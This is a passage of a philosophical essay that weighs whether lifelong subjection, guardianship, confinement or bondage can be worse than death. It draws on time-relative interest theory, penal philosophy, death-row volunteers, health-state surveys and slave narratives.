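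Broome objects that if we go by interests that vary with time, we will reach conflicting conclusions about what to do. In his example, a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in 30 years unless a doctor treats it now, and she can treat only one. Today the adult has the stronger interest in living beyond that date. In 30 years the newborn will be 30, with more life ahead than the other patient, and will have the stronger interest. So it seems the doctor should treat the adult now but later reverse that decision if she could. Millum replies that we should assess how bad a death is at the time when it would happen, so the doctor should treat the newborn. Dossena agrees, because both patients will be alive in 30 years whatever the doctor does. By the same reasoning, a newborn has as strong a claim against a decree that will strip people of their rights when they turn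 30 as she would if she were already nearly 30.

### Counting a lasting harm once

The figure of 16.8 is the strength of the subjected person's interest at age 20 in avoiding subjection. She will have another such interest at 21, another at 22, and so on. If all the interests that an action affects matter, it may seem that we should add them up.

The sum quickly gives absurd results. If v is the value of a disempowered year, an adult with 50 such years left loses 1 − v in each of them. She has 50 of these years ahead at the start, 49 a year later, and eventually one. Ignoring the discount for simplicity, the total is (50 + 49 + … + 1) × (1 − v), or 1,275 × (1 − v). Death frustrates an interest of 50 and leaves no later interests to add. Political subjection scores 510 and comfortable guardianship 127.5, so both count as far worse than death. A lasting ailment that made each year only 5 per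 cent worse would score about 64, so it would also count as worse than death.

Adding up interests across moments also gives strange results when we compare deaths. Suppose two people die at 20 and 40, and each would otherwise have had 20 more good years. The older one had a stake in his lost years at twice as many earlier moments, but this does not make his death worse, because all those moments concern the same loss.

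One remedy is to count only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event and treat the weaker ones as already included in it. The 30-year-old's figures then return to 35 for death and 14 for subjection. For the newborn, death still scores 4 and subjection scores at least 16.8, so the reversal remains. Millum assesses an illness differently, by adding up how much it sets back a person's interests at each time it affects her. Each bad year counts once, at full strength, because she is living through it. By this method, lifelong political subjection scores 32 for the newborn and 20 for the 30-year-old. The first remedy gives the same totals if each year of subjection is a separate event, so the two remedies differ only in how finely they divide the harm.

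Assessing the years separately causes a new problem. The adult's death still counts for 35, because when she dies she is only partly connected to the years she loses. Lifelong confinement takes away 0.8 a year, and no discount applies when each year is assessed as it comes, so it counts for 40. A confined adult would then have a stronger claim than a dying adult, even though her life is still worth living. The same would be true of any disempowered life worth less than 0.3 a year. Millum could avoid this by treating adults as fully connected to their futures, in line with what he says about five-year-olds. That is harder for McMahan, who thinks that connections weaken over time. He would do better to discount both harms from the same starting point when the victim is an adult.

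### Why death is not the better fate for the infant

Even if the newborn has a stronger claim against subjection than against death, it does not follow that letting her die is kinder than letting her grow up as a subject. The rescuer compared one infant's death with another infant's subjection. When the choice is between death and subjection for the same infant, we have to use her interests at the time of the choice. By that measure, death is a loss of 4 and subjection a loss of 1.6, so even her weak present interest favours living. Millum makes the same correction in his own example. A disability that halves the value of life scores 40 over a lifetime, against 20 for a newborn's death, but it scores only 10 when measured by the newborn's interests at the time.

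Her later interests do not support death either. At 20 she will want to be free, but dying in infancy would not have given her freedom. McMahan discusses a day-old infant with a disease that will kill him now unless a doctor treats him, and will certainly kill him at about 35 if the doctor does. His death at 35 would frustrate a much stronger interest than his death now would. The doctor should still save him, because if he dies now, the only interest in living he ever has will be frustrated, and if he lives, he will never have an interest that dying in infancy would have served better.

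Broome thinks that this reasoning leads to contradiction. He represents lives by their well-being in successive periods. A life of (1, −1, 4) is better than a life of (1, 1, 1), which is better than a life of (1) that ends after the first period. But someone at the end of the first period may be so weakly connected to the good third period that it is in her interest to die rather than live through the bad second one. Then (1) seems better than (1, −1, 4), which makes the ranking circular. McMahan answers that the first two comparisons concern the value of whole lives, while the last concerns a person's interests at a particular time. The two can differ, as they did for the prisoner with 20 harsh years ahead of her.

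### Interests that exist only if the child lives

McMahan now doubts that later interests can be handled so simply. He separates independent interests, which will exist whatever we do, from dependent interests, which will exist only if we make a particular choice. If someone sets a bomb that will injure a child in a hundred years, the child's interest in avoiding injury is independent of setting the bomb. If Thomas is a newborn who will live whether or not anyone frees him, his adult interest in freedom is also independent. If Maria is a newborn who will die unless someone rescues her, all her adult interests depend on the rescue.

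In two of McMahan's cases, dependent interests seem to matter a great deal. In both, a fetus will die painlessly unless a doctor treats it at once. In Suffering Now, the treatment brings a few weeks of moderate suffering, then some neutral years, then many happy ones. In Suffering Later, it brings a few weeks of mild pleasure, then some neutral years, then months of intense suffering before death. The fetus has almost no present interest in anything that happens years later. Yet McMahan expects most people to favour treatment in Suffering Now, and he opposes it in Suffering Later.

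McMahan considers a view that explains only his judgment about Suffering Later. On the Asymmetric Interest Account, future suffering counts at full strength even if the individual has no stake now in avoiding it, while future benefits count only as far as she has a stake in them now. This seems to favour letting every infant die, since every life contains some suffering. McMahan avoids that result by holding that a benefit can make up for suffering if someone lives, even when it gives no reason to keep her alive. The good parts of a life in political subjection, comfortable guardianship or bearable confinement can therefore offset the bad parts. Eighty years of harsh bondage would total −16, with nothing to offset that remainder. On this account, then, an early death is better for an infant only when D is below zero, which is also when it is better on the deprivation account.

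Suffering Now is a stronger objection to the reversal. If the happiness of the later person is a strong reason to treat the fetus, then the 80 good years a dying newborn could have should be a strong reason to save her, whatever her present interest in them. McMahan prefers a version of his account on which dependent benefits give weaker reasons. On that version, the newborn's 80 years outweigh the 16.8 at stake in the other child's subjection if dependent benefits count for more than about a fifth of their ordinary weight. Millum's way of counting gives 32 instead of 16.8, so they would have to count for more than two-fifths.

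McMahan does not need such a steep discount for his main purpose. Replying to the philosopher Tim Campbell in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, he prefers giving a young adult 40 more years to giving a newborn 80. That requires an ordinary benefit to count for just over twice as much as a dependent one of the same size. He could therefore put young adults before newborns and still put a dying newborn before a subjected one. Someone who cares only about personal claims may not accept this solution, because McMahan compares the reason to save an individual who has only just begun to exist with the reason to create a happy person, and nobody has a claim to be created.

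Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, thinks that the preference for young adults leads to a circular ranking. In his example, two sick newborns, Alex and Ben, could receive one of three treatments. With the first, Alex dies as a newborn and Ben lives to 80. With the second, Alex lives to 30 and Ben to 80. With the third, Alex lives to 70 and Ben dies as a newborn. The example has the same structure if Alex is subjected at 30 instead of dying.

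| Option | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies as a newborn | Lives in freedom to 81 |
| Y | Lives in political subjection to 80 | Lives in freedom to 81 |
| Z | Lives in freedom to 80 | Dies as a newborn |

The rescuer should choose Y over X, because Y is better for Alex and no worse for Ben. The reversal implies that she should choose Z over Y, because Alex's interest of 16.8 in freedom outweighs Ben's interest of about 4 in living. But she should also choose X over Z, because X gives one child a slightly longer free life than Z gives the other, so her preferences form a cycle. Campbell warns that someone with such preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original option and less money. In the case he discusses, he recommends giving up the preference for young adults over newborns.

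McMahan accepts the circle in Campbell's case. He explains that if the only options are the two in which Alex lives, Alex is certain to reach adulthood, so his adult interests count fully. If Alex could also die in infancy, whether he will have adult interests depends on the choice, so they count for less. When all three options are available, McMahan chooses the one that gives both children some life. Alex cannot reasonably complain that he should have had the longer life at Ben's expense, because if the rescuer had ruled out giving both children some life, the rescuer should have saved Ben and let Alex die.

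This reply works less well for subjection. A regime that offers only Y and Z would have to free Alex, but it could make his continued subjection the right choice by adding an option that nobody wants, in which he dies. Campbell denies that such an option should change how Y and Z compare. Most people would probably choose Y in both situations because nobody dies in it, so the preference for Z seems to be the mistake. This is a reason to give a newborn's death more weight than a connection of 0.05 allows.

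### Growing up in subjection

It is also uncertain whether the adult has a strong interest in not having grown up in subjection, which is the other side of the reversal. McMahan's case Pregnancy Options shows why. A pregnant woman will have frequent mild pain for the rest of her life unless she has an abortion or takes a pill. The pill would injure her fetus and cause the child similar pain throughout adulthood. Taking the pill seems wrong, and the natural explanation is that it frustrates the child's later interests. But the injured child will grow up to have a career, friends, a partner and perhaps children whom he would not have had if he had developed normally, so most of what he cares about would be missing from the healthier life.

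McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem. His fullest example is a woman who ignores medical advice during pregnancy and has a daughter with spina bifida, a serious defect of the spine. The condition affects whom the daughter meets, what work she does and what she comes to value. If she could see the life she would have had without the condition, she might think of the person living that life as someone else. McMahan concludes that she may never have a self-interested reason to regret the condition, even though her life is less good because of it.

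The same could be true of a person who grows up without political rights or under an irremovable guardian. By 40 she loves a husband she met through her assigned work, and she is devoted to a town where she would never have lived had she been free. She can reasonably be glad that nobody freed her at birth. She can still want to be freed now, because freedom tomorrow would not take away her husband or her past. An interest in being freed at 20 differs from an interest in having been freed as a baby, and the figure of 16.8 measures only the first. Freeing a newborn also changes the attachments she will form, so it does less for the interests she would have had as a subjected adult.

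Harsh treatment weakens the problem, because everyone has an interest in avoiding suffering, whatever else they care about. Someone who grows up in bondage can regret the violence and hunger without wishing to be a different person. The problem is also weak for adults. A captor who seizes Thomas at 30 frustrates Thomas's strong existing interests in his home, friends and plans, even if Thomas later forms new attachments in captivity.

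McMahan still believes that injuring a fetus is seriously wrong. When the two possible lives differ as much as the daughter's do, he compares the injury to creating a worse-off person instead of a different, better-off one. On his account, there is little moral difference between a woman who injures her fetus, reducing her child's lifetime well-being from 1,300 to 1,000, and a woman who implants an embryo that will have 1,000 when she could have implanted another that would have had 1,300. Both acts may be wrong, but the person who grows from the implanted embryo has no obvious complaint if their life is worth living. This makes his account an awkward basis for a strong personal claim against subjection from birth.

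On a simpler account, subjection harms the infant by making her life as a whole less good. Her loss is then 32, however she later feels about it. But her death is a loss of 80 by the same measure, so the reversal disappears. It holds only on a mixed view like Millum's, which discounts the loss of life by death but not losses within a continuing life. His reason for the difference is that someone will be there to live through the bad years. The Divergent Lives Problem weakens that reason, because that person may not wish she had had the other life.

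Broome suggests also counting people's interests in their own past. Looking back, he thinks dying in infancy would have been a great loss to him, and a contented subject could say the same. McMahan replies that nobody can frustrate such an interest, because an infant who dies never becomes an adult who looks back. If these interests gave us reasons, they would also count against contraception. He adds that a woman of 60 may be glad of her choice of university because of the people she met through it, even though another university would have given her a better life, so gladness about the past is poor evidence of what was in a person's interest at the time.

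### When the ruler remakes the person

So far, a person's connection to her future has been the same whether she is free or subjugated. But a ruler might deliberately weaken that connection by changing what people remember, value and want. Dossena discusses a case from McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* that shows how much this could matter. You are 20 and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would give you about 60 more happy years, but it would erase all your memories and radically change your character and values. McMahan thinks most people would at least hesitate to take it, and many would strongly object.

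Suppose a ruler puts a 30-year-old under comfortable guardianship and changes her so thoroughly that her average connection to her future falls from 0.7 to 0.1. She has 50 years left, and a year under guardianship is worth 0.9 of a free year. Her interest in her free future was 50 × 0.7, or 35, which is what she would lose by dying. Under guardianship without the change, she would lose 50 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 3.5. With the change, her interest in the life ahead is only 50 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5, so she loses 30.5, even if the later person is perfectly happy. As the connection approaches zero, her loss approaches the loss from death, but it never exceeds it as long as the new life is worth living.

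For harsh bondage, the same formula implies that erasing a victim's personality before enslaving her would make the bondage less of a harm to her, which is very hard to accept. With her mind intact, she faces a future worth −10 × 0.7, or −7, and her total loss is 42. If the ruler first remakes her, that future counts for only −1, and her loss falls to 36. McMahan's own example of torture after a complete erasure counts against this result, since he thinks the victim would have reason to fear the torture.

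Luciano Cunha presses a similar objection, which Dossena reports. A man who will develop Alzheimer's disease must go through either severe pain while his mind is intact or much worse pain after the disease has cut his psychological ties to his present self. Cunha thinks the man should clearly choose the lesser pain. Dossena agrees and proposes an amendment. If the man will exist later whatever he chooses, his later interest in avoiding pain gives him an indirect reason to care about that pain now, though perhaps a somewhat weaker reason than a direct interest would give. The amendment explains why the enslaved person's fear makes sense, but it moves the account away from its original idea that a person's present relation to their future self determines how strong their self-concern should be.

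Most political indoctrination changes a person much less than total amnesia would. McMahan considers an atheist who expects to become a Christian at 90 and an atheist again by 95. At 90 the man may hate the thought of living on as an atheist, but McMahan thinks this need not weaken his connection to the later man much. He may be disturbed precisely because the atheist will be so closely related to him. A subject who learns to love the regime but keeps her memories, skills and affection for her family would likewise lose only a little of her connection to her later self. If her conversion is a serious harm to her, the formula misses most of that harm.

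She may also have good reason to resist a change that would leave her content. In one of Parfit's examples, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit land and fears he will lose his ideals. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to do so, even if he later begs her. Many of Parfit's readers find this rational, although it is against the interests he expects to have. A person about to undergo re-education could likewise ask a friend to get her out later, even if by then she says she wants to stay. Her earlier interest in being rescued would conflict with her later interest in staying, and McMahan's account has no general rule for which one the friend should follow.

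## Whether lives under subjugation can be worse than death

Disempowerment takes more from a person than death does only if D, the value of the life she has left, is below zero. The standard example used an assumed value of −0.2 a year for harsh bondage. It is harder to establish whether any real life has negative value, partly because people can mean different things when they call a fate "worse than death".

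People who say that a life under subjugation is worse than death may mean that the captive's future would be bad for her overall, so that dying now would be better for her. This is a fate worse than death in the strict sense. They may instead mean that she would rather be dead, or that she would risk death to escape. Or they may only be repeating what she said, while she was still free, about which fate she would choose. Preferences, risks and predictions are easier to observe than the value of a life, but none of them settles whether that life is worse than death. A prisoner may want to die because he feels guilty about what he did, even though he has good years ahead of him. Another may be so afraid of dying, or so unwilling to leave her children, that she clings to a life that is bad for her.

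Willingness to risk death is especially weak evidence that a life is worse than death. Suppose a captive can try to escape, and the guards will either kill her or fail to stop her. Let death have a value of 0, life in captivity a value of D, and life in freedom a value of F. If p is the chance that the guards kill her, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × F, while staying is worth D. The attempt is better for her as long as p is below 1 − D/F, which can be true even if her life in captivity is better than death.

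| Case | D | Highest risk of death worth taking to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh bondage | −10 | Any risk, even certain death |
| Lifelong confinement | 10 | 80 per cent |
| Political subjection | 30 | 40 per cent |
| Comfortable guardianship | 45 | 10 per cent |

A prisoner who runs for the fence with a three-in-four chance of dying may still have a life worth living. She takes the risk because freedom would be so much better than captivity, and people who fight for their freedom may reason the same way.

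### Beccaria, Mill and Kant on lifelong servitude

The closest comparison people have actually had to make is between execution and life imprisonment, in debates about punishment. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, the Milanese jurist Beccaria proposed in the 1760s replacing execution with perpetual servitude, which he thought would deter people better. An execution is over quickly, but a convict labouring in chains year after year keeps reminding onlookers how crime is punished. Beccaria also argued that fanaticism, vanity or despair can help a man face execution, but that no courage lasts through endless misery.

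Beccaria then had to explain why such a frightening punishment was not as cruel as death. He conceded that no punishment would be crueller if all the slave's miserable moments came at once, but said they were spread over a lifetime. He argued that servitude is "more terrible to the spectator than to the sufferer himself" because the spectator adds up all the misery in advance, while the convict is occupied with the present, becomes hardened by habit and finds consolations unknown to outsiders.

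It matters little that the misery is scattered over time, because fifty years at −0.2 add up to −10 even if the convict never thinks about the total. Beccaria also compares the slave's suffering with the pain of dying and leaves out the life that an executed man loses. His remarks about habit and consolation matter more, because they suggest that each year of servitude is less bad than it looks from outside.

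A century later, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of the British Parliament, argued the opposite in his *Speech In Favor of Capital Punishment* of 21 April 1868. He defended hanging for aggravated murder because he thought a quick death was more humane than a long life of hard labour in "a living tomb", where the convict has no pleasant sights or sounds and can hope for nothing more than a slightly better diet. Mill knew that every legal code treated hard labour as the milder sentence, and that condemned men were thankful to get it. He thought they were misled because hard labour has no single terrifying moment and death has the added terror of the unknown. In his view, people always underestimate the harshness of long punishments and greatly overestimate the harshness of death, since death only hastens what would have happened anyway.

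Beccaria thought outsiders overestimate the misery of lifelong servitude, and Mill thought they underestimate it. Both wanted a punishment that looks worse than it is, because it would deter people with the least suffering, and each claimed this advantage for the penalty he already favoured. Mill's remark about hastening death is also weaker for a prisoner of 30, who might lose 50 years. His argument is most convincing for the tomb he describes, which is closer to harsh bondage than to bearable confinement with books and visits.

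According to *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, whether penal servitude for life is worse than death depends on the prisoner. Kant imagined that a court had let the Scottish rebels of the 1740s choose between the two. Some, such as Lord Balmerino, believed they were doing their duty to the House of Stuart, while others acted out of self-interest. Kant expected a man of honour to choose death, because he values honour above life, and a knave to choose servitude, because he prefers even a shameful life to none. Sentencing them all to servitude would therefore punish the honourable man too severely and the knave too lightly. Kant concluded that the court should execute both.

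Kant's example concerns which fate the men would choose, and it does not show that the honourable man's life in prison would contain more bad than good. He might find it bearable and still think it beneath him. He chooses death partly to avoid the shame of a convict's life, and Thomas, who has committed no crime, has less reason to feel that shame. Kant also wrote, in arguing that murderers must die, that there is no "proportion between Life, however painful, and Death". If he meant this literally, suffering and death cannot be compared, so no amount of suffering could be as bad as death or worse. But he compared them himself when he called servitude the harsher sentence for one man and death the harsher sentence for the other.

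### Whether execution is worse than life in prison

In *Capital Punishment*, Cholbi writes that supporters and opponents of the death penalty share an assumption, which he calls the Ultimate Thesis, that death is the most severe type of punishment a society may permissibly consider. He treats the thesis as a generalisation with exceptions and asks whether death is generally more severe than life imprisonment without release. He thinks the usual arguments for the thesis fail, including the argument that death is irrevocable.

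Some of these arguments appeal to the manner of death. An executed prisoner dies at a time and place that officials choose, and sometimes in agony. Cholbi cites an estimate by the political scientist Austin Sarat that 3 per cent of American executions between 1890 and 2010 went badly wrong. But a prisoner serving a life sentence also dies in a place he would not have chosen, after enduring many more years of searches and surveillance.

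On the deprivation account of death's badness, executing a prisoner who would otherwise spend his life in confinement takes from him only that confined life. This is a serious loss for a young man with decades of tolerable life ahead, but execution might even benefit an ageing, chronically ill prisoner in a brutal jail. Cholbi calls this implication perverse, because execution looks better by comparison as prisons get worse. He does not think the special badness of annihilation makes execution worse than life imprisonment, because the prisoner would die anyway, and execution changes only when and how.

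Burkett (2026) argues in *(Not) Punishable By Death (Part 2)* that if an offender's remaining life would contain nothing good, execution deprives him of nothing, yet people would still say that he had received his sentence. Burkett takes this as one reason to doubt that the death penalty has to harm anyone, and so to doubt that it is a punishment. The example shows that a death can be harmless to the person who dies, but it gives no reason to think this is common. Most prisoners presumably have something good left to lose.

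Cholbi also notes that life imprisonment, like a death sentence, expresses that the offender has no place in society, and that a lifetime of hard labour or forced medical experiments might express just as much contempt as execution. Cholbi suspects that we judge how much condemnation a punishment expresses by how much it hurts. If so, condemnation cannot explain why death is the more severe punishment.

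Cholbi's own proposal concerns life under a death sentence. Most people know that they will die but keep the thought vague and distant. Cholbi agrees with the anthropologist Ernest Becker that this protects them from terror, and he cites experiments in which reminders of death made people more anxious. A condemned prisoner has no such protection. He wears special clothes and lives in a separate wing called death row, often in solitary confinement. In the United States he may wait decades, and courts may set an execution date and then postpone it more than once. Thinking hard about death can help someone in the last weeks of life, but a condemned prisoner has to do it for a large part of his life.

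Cholbi imagines a man who goes through twenty years of appeals and postponements before the courts clear him and he walks free. He has suffered the terror of awaiting execution although nobody killed him. This harm comes from anticipating death, not from death itself, so someone who dies suddenly doesn't suffer it. Maria has one night to dread her execution, and a person whose killer strikes without warning has no time to dread anything. The same terror can make captivity worse, because it lowers the value of the remaining years of a slave whose master may kill him on any day.

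Cholbi doubts that his proposal proves the Ultimate Thesis. He cannot say whether the terror of a death sentence outweighs the extra years that a life sentence allows. He thinks a condemned prisoner whose appeals could at best win him life imprisonment could rationally either pursue them or give them up.

### Prisoners who choose execution

Some prisoners have chosen death over life in prison. James Robertson went to prison in Florida in 1980, when he was 17, and further convictions while he was there kept lengthening his sentence. In 2008 he strangled his sleeping cellmate, Frank Hart, who was eight days from release. CBS News' *Florida set to execute man who strangled cellmate* reports that he told investigators he wanted a death sentence so that he would not live out his days in prison. He pleaded guilty, waived his appeals and repeated his decision to a judge in October 2026. AP's *Florida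 executes a prisoner who killed his cellmate* (2026) reports that Florida executed him that month. Because he held to this wish for almost eighteen years, his conduct is very strong evidence that he preferred death to spending his life in prison.

The choices of prisoners who volunteer for execution are harder to interpret. Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Sentenced Prisoners Volunteer for Execution at Ten Times Civilian Suicide Rate* covers 165 prisoners who gave up appeals or otherwise hastened their executions between 1977 and October 2024. They account for about one in ten executions, and 87 per cent had a history of mental illness, substance abuse or both. An earlier count by the law professor John Blume, cited in Davis Vanguard's *Jeremy Williams Execution Sparks Debate on Mental Health in Death Penalty Cases* (2026), covers 106 of these volunteers. At least 30 had tried to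 kill themselves before, and 14 had illnesses related to schizophrenia. Mental illness can make a life worse, so a sick prisoner may be right that he has little to live for. But depression can also stop people from seeing that their lives could improve.

Few condemned prisoners volunteer for execution, but volunteering is more common among them than suicide is outside prison. The Death Penalty Information Center puts the volunteering rate at about 137 per 100,000 death row prisoners, compared with a suicide rate of 129.7 on death row and 14.2 in the general population. Defence lawyers report that nearly all their condemned clients consider volunteering at some point, but most change their minds. White men make up 84 per cent of volunteers but only 46 per cent of people sentenced to death, while Black men make up 5 per cent of volunteers and 41 per cent of those sentenced. Nobody has fully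 explained this gap, but it suggests that people's readiness to die depends on more than how bad their imprisonment is.

Prisoners who volunteer for execution give many reasons, and only some concern how good or bad the rest of their lives would be. Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution Volunteers* (2024) includes Terry Jess Dennis, who told a Nevada court that he preferred death to another 15 or 20 years in prison. But Charles Roache wanted to show remorse, Clay King Smith wanted to spare his victims' families, and Robert Lee Massie was protesting how slowly California carried out death sentences. Richard Wayne Smith did not want to wait for hepatitis C to kill him. In AP's *Alabama inmate seeks his execution*, James Osgood says both that he forfeited his own life by taking another and that he is tired and no longer feels as if he exists. He thought other prisoners were considering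 the same step because life without parole scared them more than death.

The alternative to execution is also unclear in many of these cases. A successful appeal might bring a life sentence, a new trial or freedom, while an unsuccessful one brings more years on death row before execution. A prisoner who abandons an appeal may be rejecting that risk, or the kind of waiting Cholbi describes, without thinking that ordinary life imprisonment is worse than death.

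Prisoners' responses to having a death sentence commuted to life imprisonment reveal less than they seem to about whether people would rather die than live in captivity. In December 2024, President Joe Biden commuted the sentences of 37 federal prisoners on death row (Weissert and Superville, 2024, *Biden commutes sentences of 37 of 40 federal death row inmates*). Two of them, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis, asked the courts to exempt them, though other prisoners and their lawyers saw the commutations as a godsend (Andone, *They were sentenced to death*). According to PolitiFact, the two who objected claimed to be innocent and argued that judges would examine their appeals less closely once they were off death row. They were accepting a risk of death to keep a better chance of freedom, and did not say that they would rather die. The silence of the other 35 shows little about what they wanted,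 because a 1927 Supreme Court ruling, quoted by LexBlog, held that a president does not need the convict's consent.

These cases concern lifelong confinement, mostly in its harsher forms. They suggest that some people find it worse than death but most do not, or at least do not act as if they did. They have little bearing on political subjection or comfortable guardianship, where people keep most of what prisoners lose.

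### Health states that people rate below death

Health researchers have tried to measure how bad a life has to be before people rate it below death. In a time trade-off survey, people say how many years of healthy life they would give up to avoid a period of illness. The scale runs as it does in the standard example, with a healthy year worth 1 and being dead worth 0. One version of the task offers a choice between two lives. In the first, a person has ten healthy years, then ten years in a bad state of health, and then dies. In the second, she has x healthy years and then dies. If v is the value of a year in the bad state, and she finds the two lives equally good, then:

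10 + 10v = x, so v = (x − 10)/10

Suppose a person finds eight good years followed by death exactly as good as ten good years followed by ten years in a bad state. She would give up two good years to avoid the ten bad ones. If a good year is worth 1 and death is worth 0, each bad year is worth −0.2, the same as a year of harsh bondage.

The results depend heavily on the method. Paul Dolan's *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997) used interviews with about 3,000 British adults to value 243 combinations of problems with mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and mood. About a third scored below zero, meaning worse than death, and the lowest score was −0.594. *Valuing Health-Related Quality of Life* (2018), by Devlin and colleagues, surveyed 996 adults in England using a more detailed description of health and a different trade-off task and statistical model. Only about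 one state in twenty scored below zero, and the lowest score was −0.285. People in both surveys were mostly imagining states they had never been in, so their scores are closer to predictions than to reports of experience.

For *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses* (2016), Rubin and colleagues put similar questions to 180 seriously ill hospital patients aged 60 or over, who were closer to the conditions they were judging. More than half said that it would be as bad as death or worse to be incontinent, to depend on a breathing machine or feeding tube, or to be unable to get out of bed. Many did not have the condition in question, so they were still predicting what it would be like. The result also combines patients who thought a condition was worse than death with those who thought it was equally bad.

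People with severe disabilities can give very different reports of their lives. In locked-in syndrome, a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed, and may be able to communicate only by moving their eyes. In 2011, Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part in *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*. Ninety-one answered, and 65 gave enough information about their quality of life, of whom 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Only 7 per cent wanted euthanasia, although 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier.

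The survey probably makes the condition look better than it is, because it left out people who had died or were too miserable to reply. The scale also ran from the worst period of a patient's life to the best period before the illness, so no point on it represented death. A patient who answered +3 rated her life as closer to her best period than to her worst. That does not prove that D is above zero, although her not wanting to die makes it more likely. Patients' answers to the two questions about dying also differed widely, so it seems that someone can be content to live and still not want doctors to resuscitate her.

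Paralysis can take away more physical control than a prison does, but patients usually have relatives and nurses who want them to do well, while a captive may have to depend on people who despise him. The surveys are therefore better evidence about dependence under comfortable guardianship, or about the loss of free movement in confinement, than about life under a violent master.

### Why forecasts and reports differ

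Beccaria's guess that outsiders overlook habit and consolation fits the health research quite well. People who imagine paralysis tend to concentrate on the moment of loss and on what they could no longer do. They think less about the conversations, meals and television that would still fill most of a day, or about what they would learn to enjoy. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis and colleagues had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld computers at random moments for a week. The two groups had similar moods, although the healthy people expected dialysis patients to be much less happy.

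Bad predictions explain only part of the gap. A patient who calls her life good may now mean "good for someone in my position", so the word no longer refers to the same level of well-being as before. Surveys also miss people who died early. A prisoner also has a reason to sound content if a guard might read his answer.

Even sincere contentment may not show that a life is good. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen points out that a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant grief would make it impossible to carry on. Measuring their well-being by their pleasure or desires would then hide how much they lack. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about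 their condition until a government programme gave them information and a chance to discuss it, after which they began to make demands. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people shape to fit poor options.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that every deprived person is deceived about their situation. A woman who puts up with mistreatment may know exactly what is wrong with it and be making the best bargain she can. Khader criticizes a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. A captive who says he is content could have a preference that meets all three conditions, or he could have found friends and work that he would value anywhere.

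Lowered standards bear more clearly on how much a captive has lost than on the sign of D. A contented prisoner who has forgotten what freedom was like may rate his year at 0.8 when the true figure is 0.2. He has then lost far more than he thinks, but his life is still worth living. Reports of despair call for as much caution as reports of contentment. Isolation can shape a prisoner's wish to die just as poverty can shape a villager's acceptance of dirty water, and the prisoner too might think differently after a few months in better conditions.

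### Testimony from slavery

The most direct evidence comes from people who were enslaved, since neither hospitals nor most modern prisons come close to harsh bondage. Most enslaved people did not kill themselves, but that does not prove they judged their lives worth living. Olaudah Equiano's *Interesting Narrative* (1789) describes a slave ship with nets to stop captives from jumping overboard. Two men who were chained together got through the nets, and another followed. The crew recovered one of the three and flogged him for preferring death to slavery. (Historians dispute whether Equiano was born in Africa, so he may have taken this scene from other people's accounts.) Where masters punish attempted suicide, survival is partly a result of force. Religious belief, fear of dying and worry about what would happen to their families can also keep people alive.

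Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, shows how these motives can conflict. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), she recalls praying for her sick baby to live and then writes that "death is better than slavery". She later hid near her children for almost seven years in a garret that was at most three feet high. She writes that she would have chosen the garret over her life as a slave, though white people thought that life was easy. Her master had not overworked or whipped her, but he had pursued her sexually for years. Her choice is evidence that some forms of bondage are worse than very harsh confinement, but it does not show that her life in bondage was worse than death. She had also chosen the garret herself, with her children and a possible escape in mind.

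Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in Maryland, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that he often wished himself dead. He had no doubt that without the hope of being free, he would have killed himself or done something for which others would have killed him. Accounts like his come from the small number of people who escaped and could publish, often to win support for abolition. They are therefore a poor guide to how common the wish to die was, though that is no reason to dismiss what the writers say about their own wish.

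## What permanence adds to the harm

The hope of freedom kept Douglass going. A captive under a permanent regime has no such hope, and many people would say this makes her fate far worse than a long captivity that ends. But "irreversible" can mean several things, and D, the value of her remaining future, already includes some of them.

A condition may last a long time, be impossible to end, or be impossible to compensate for, or the victim may believe that there is no way out. Any one of these can be true without the others. A man of 79 who gets a life sentence may serve only a year or two, although nobody can shorten it. If rebels free a woman after 40 years, her captivity was very long but possible to end. If her captors wrongly convinced her that release was impossible, she also spent those 40 years without hope.

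D already includes every year of captivity, so adding a further harm for the number of years would count them twice. If the twentieth year is harder or easier to bear than the first, it should get a different score.

### A small chance of release

Suppose that at the end of each year a captive in harsh bondage has a 2 per cent chance of going free for good. She is certain to spend the first year in bondage, has a 0.98 chance of spending the second there, a 0.98² chance of spending the third there, and so on. Her expected number of years in bondage is:

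1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁴⁹ = (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 31.8

That leaves 18.2 expected years of freedom. If a year of bondage is worth −0.2 and a free year is worth 1, her future is worth −6.4 + 18.2, or about 11.8. With no chance of release, it is worth −10. Permanence alone makes her future worse than death instead of worth living, even though each day in bondage is no harsher.

D stays above zero as long as the yearly chance of release is more than about 0.8 per cent. At that threshold, she has slightly less than a one-in-three chance of ever getting out. The same 2 per cent chance matters much less in the milder cases.

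| Case | D without release | D with a 2 per cent yearly chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh bondage | −10 | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| Lifelong confinement | 10 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Political subjection | 30 | 37.3 | 7.3 |
| Comfortable guardianship | 45 | 46.8 | 1.8 |

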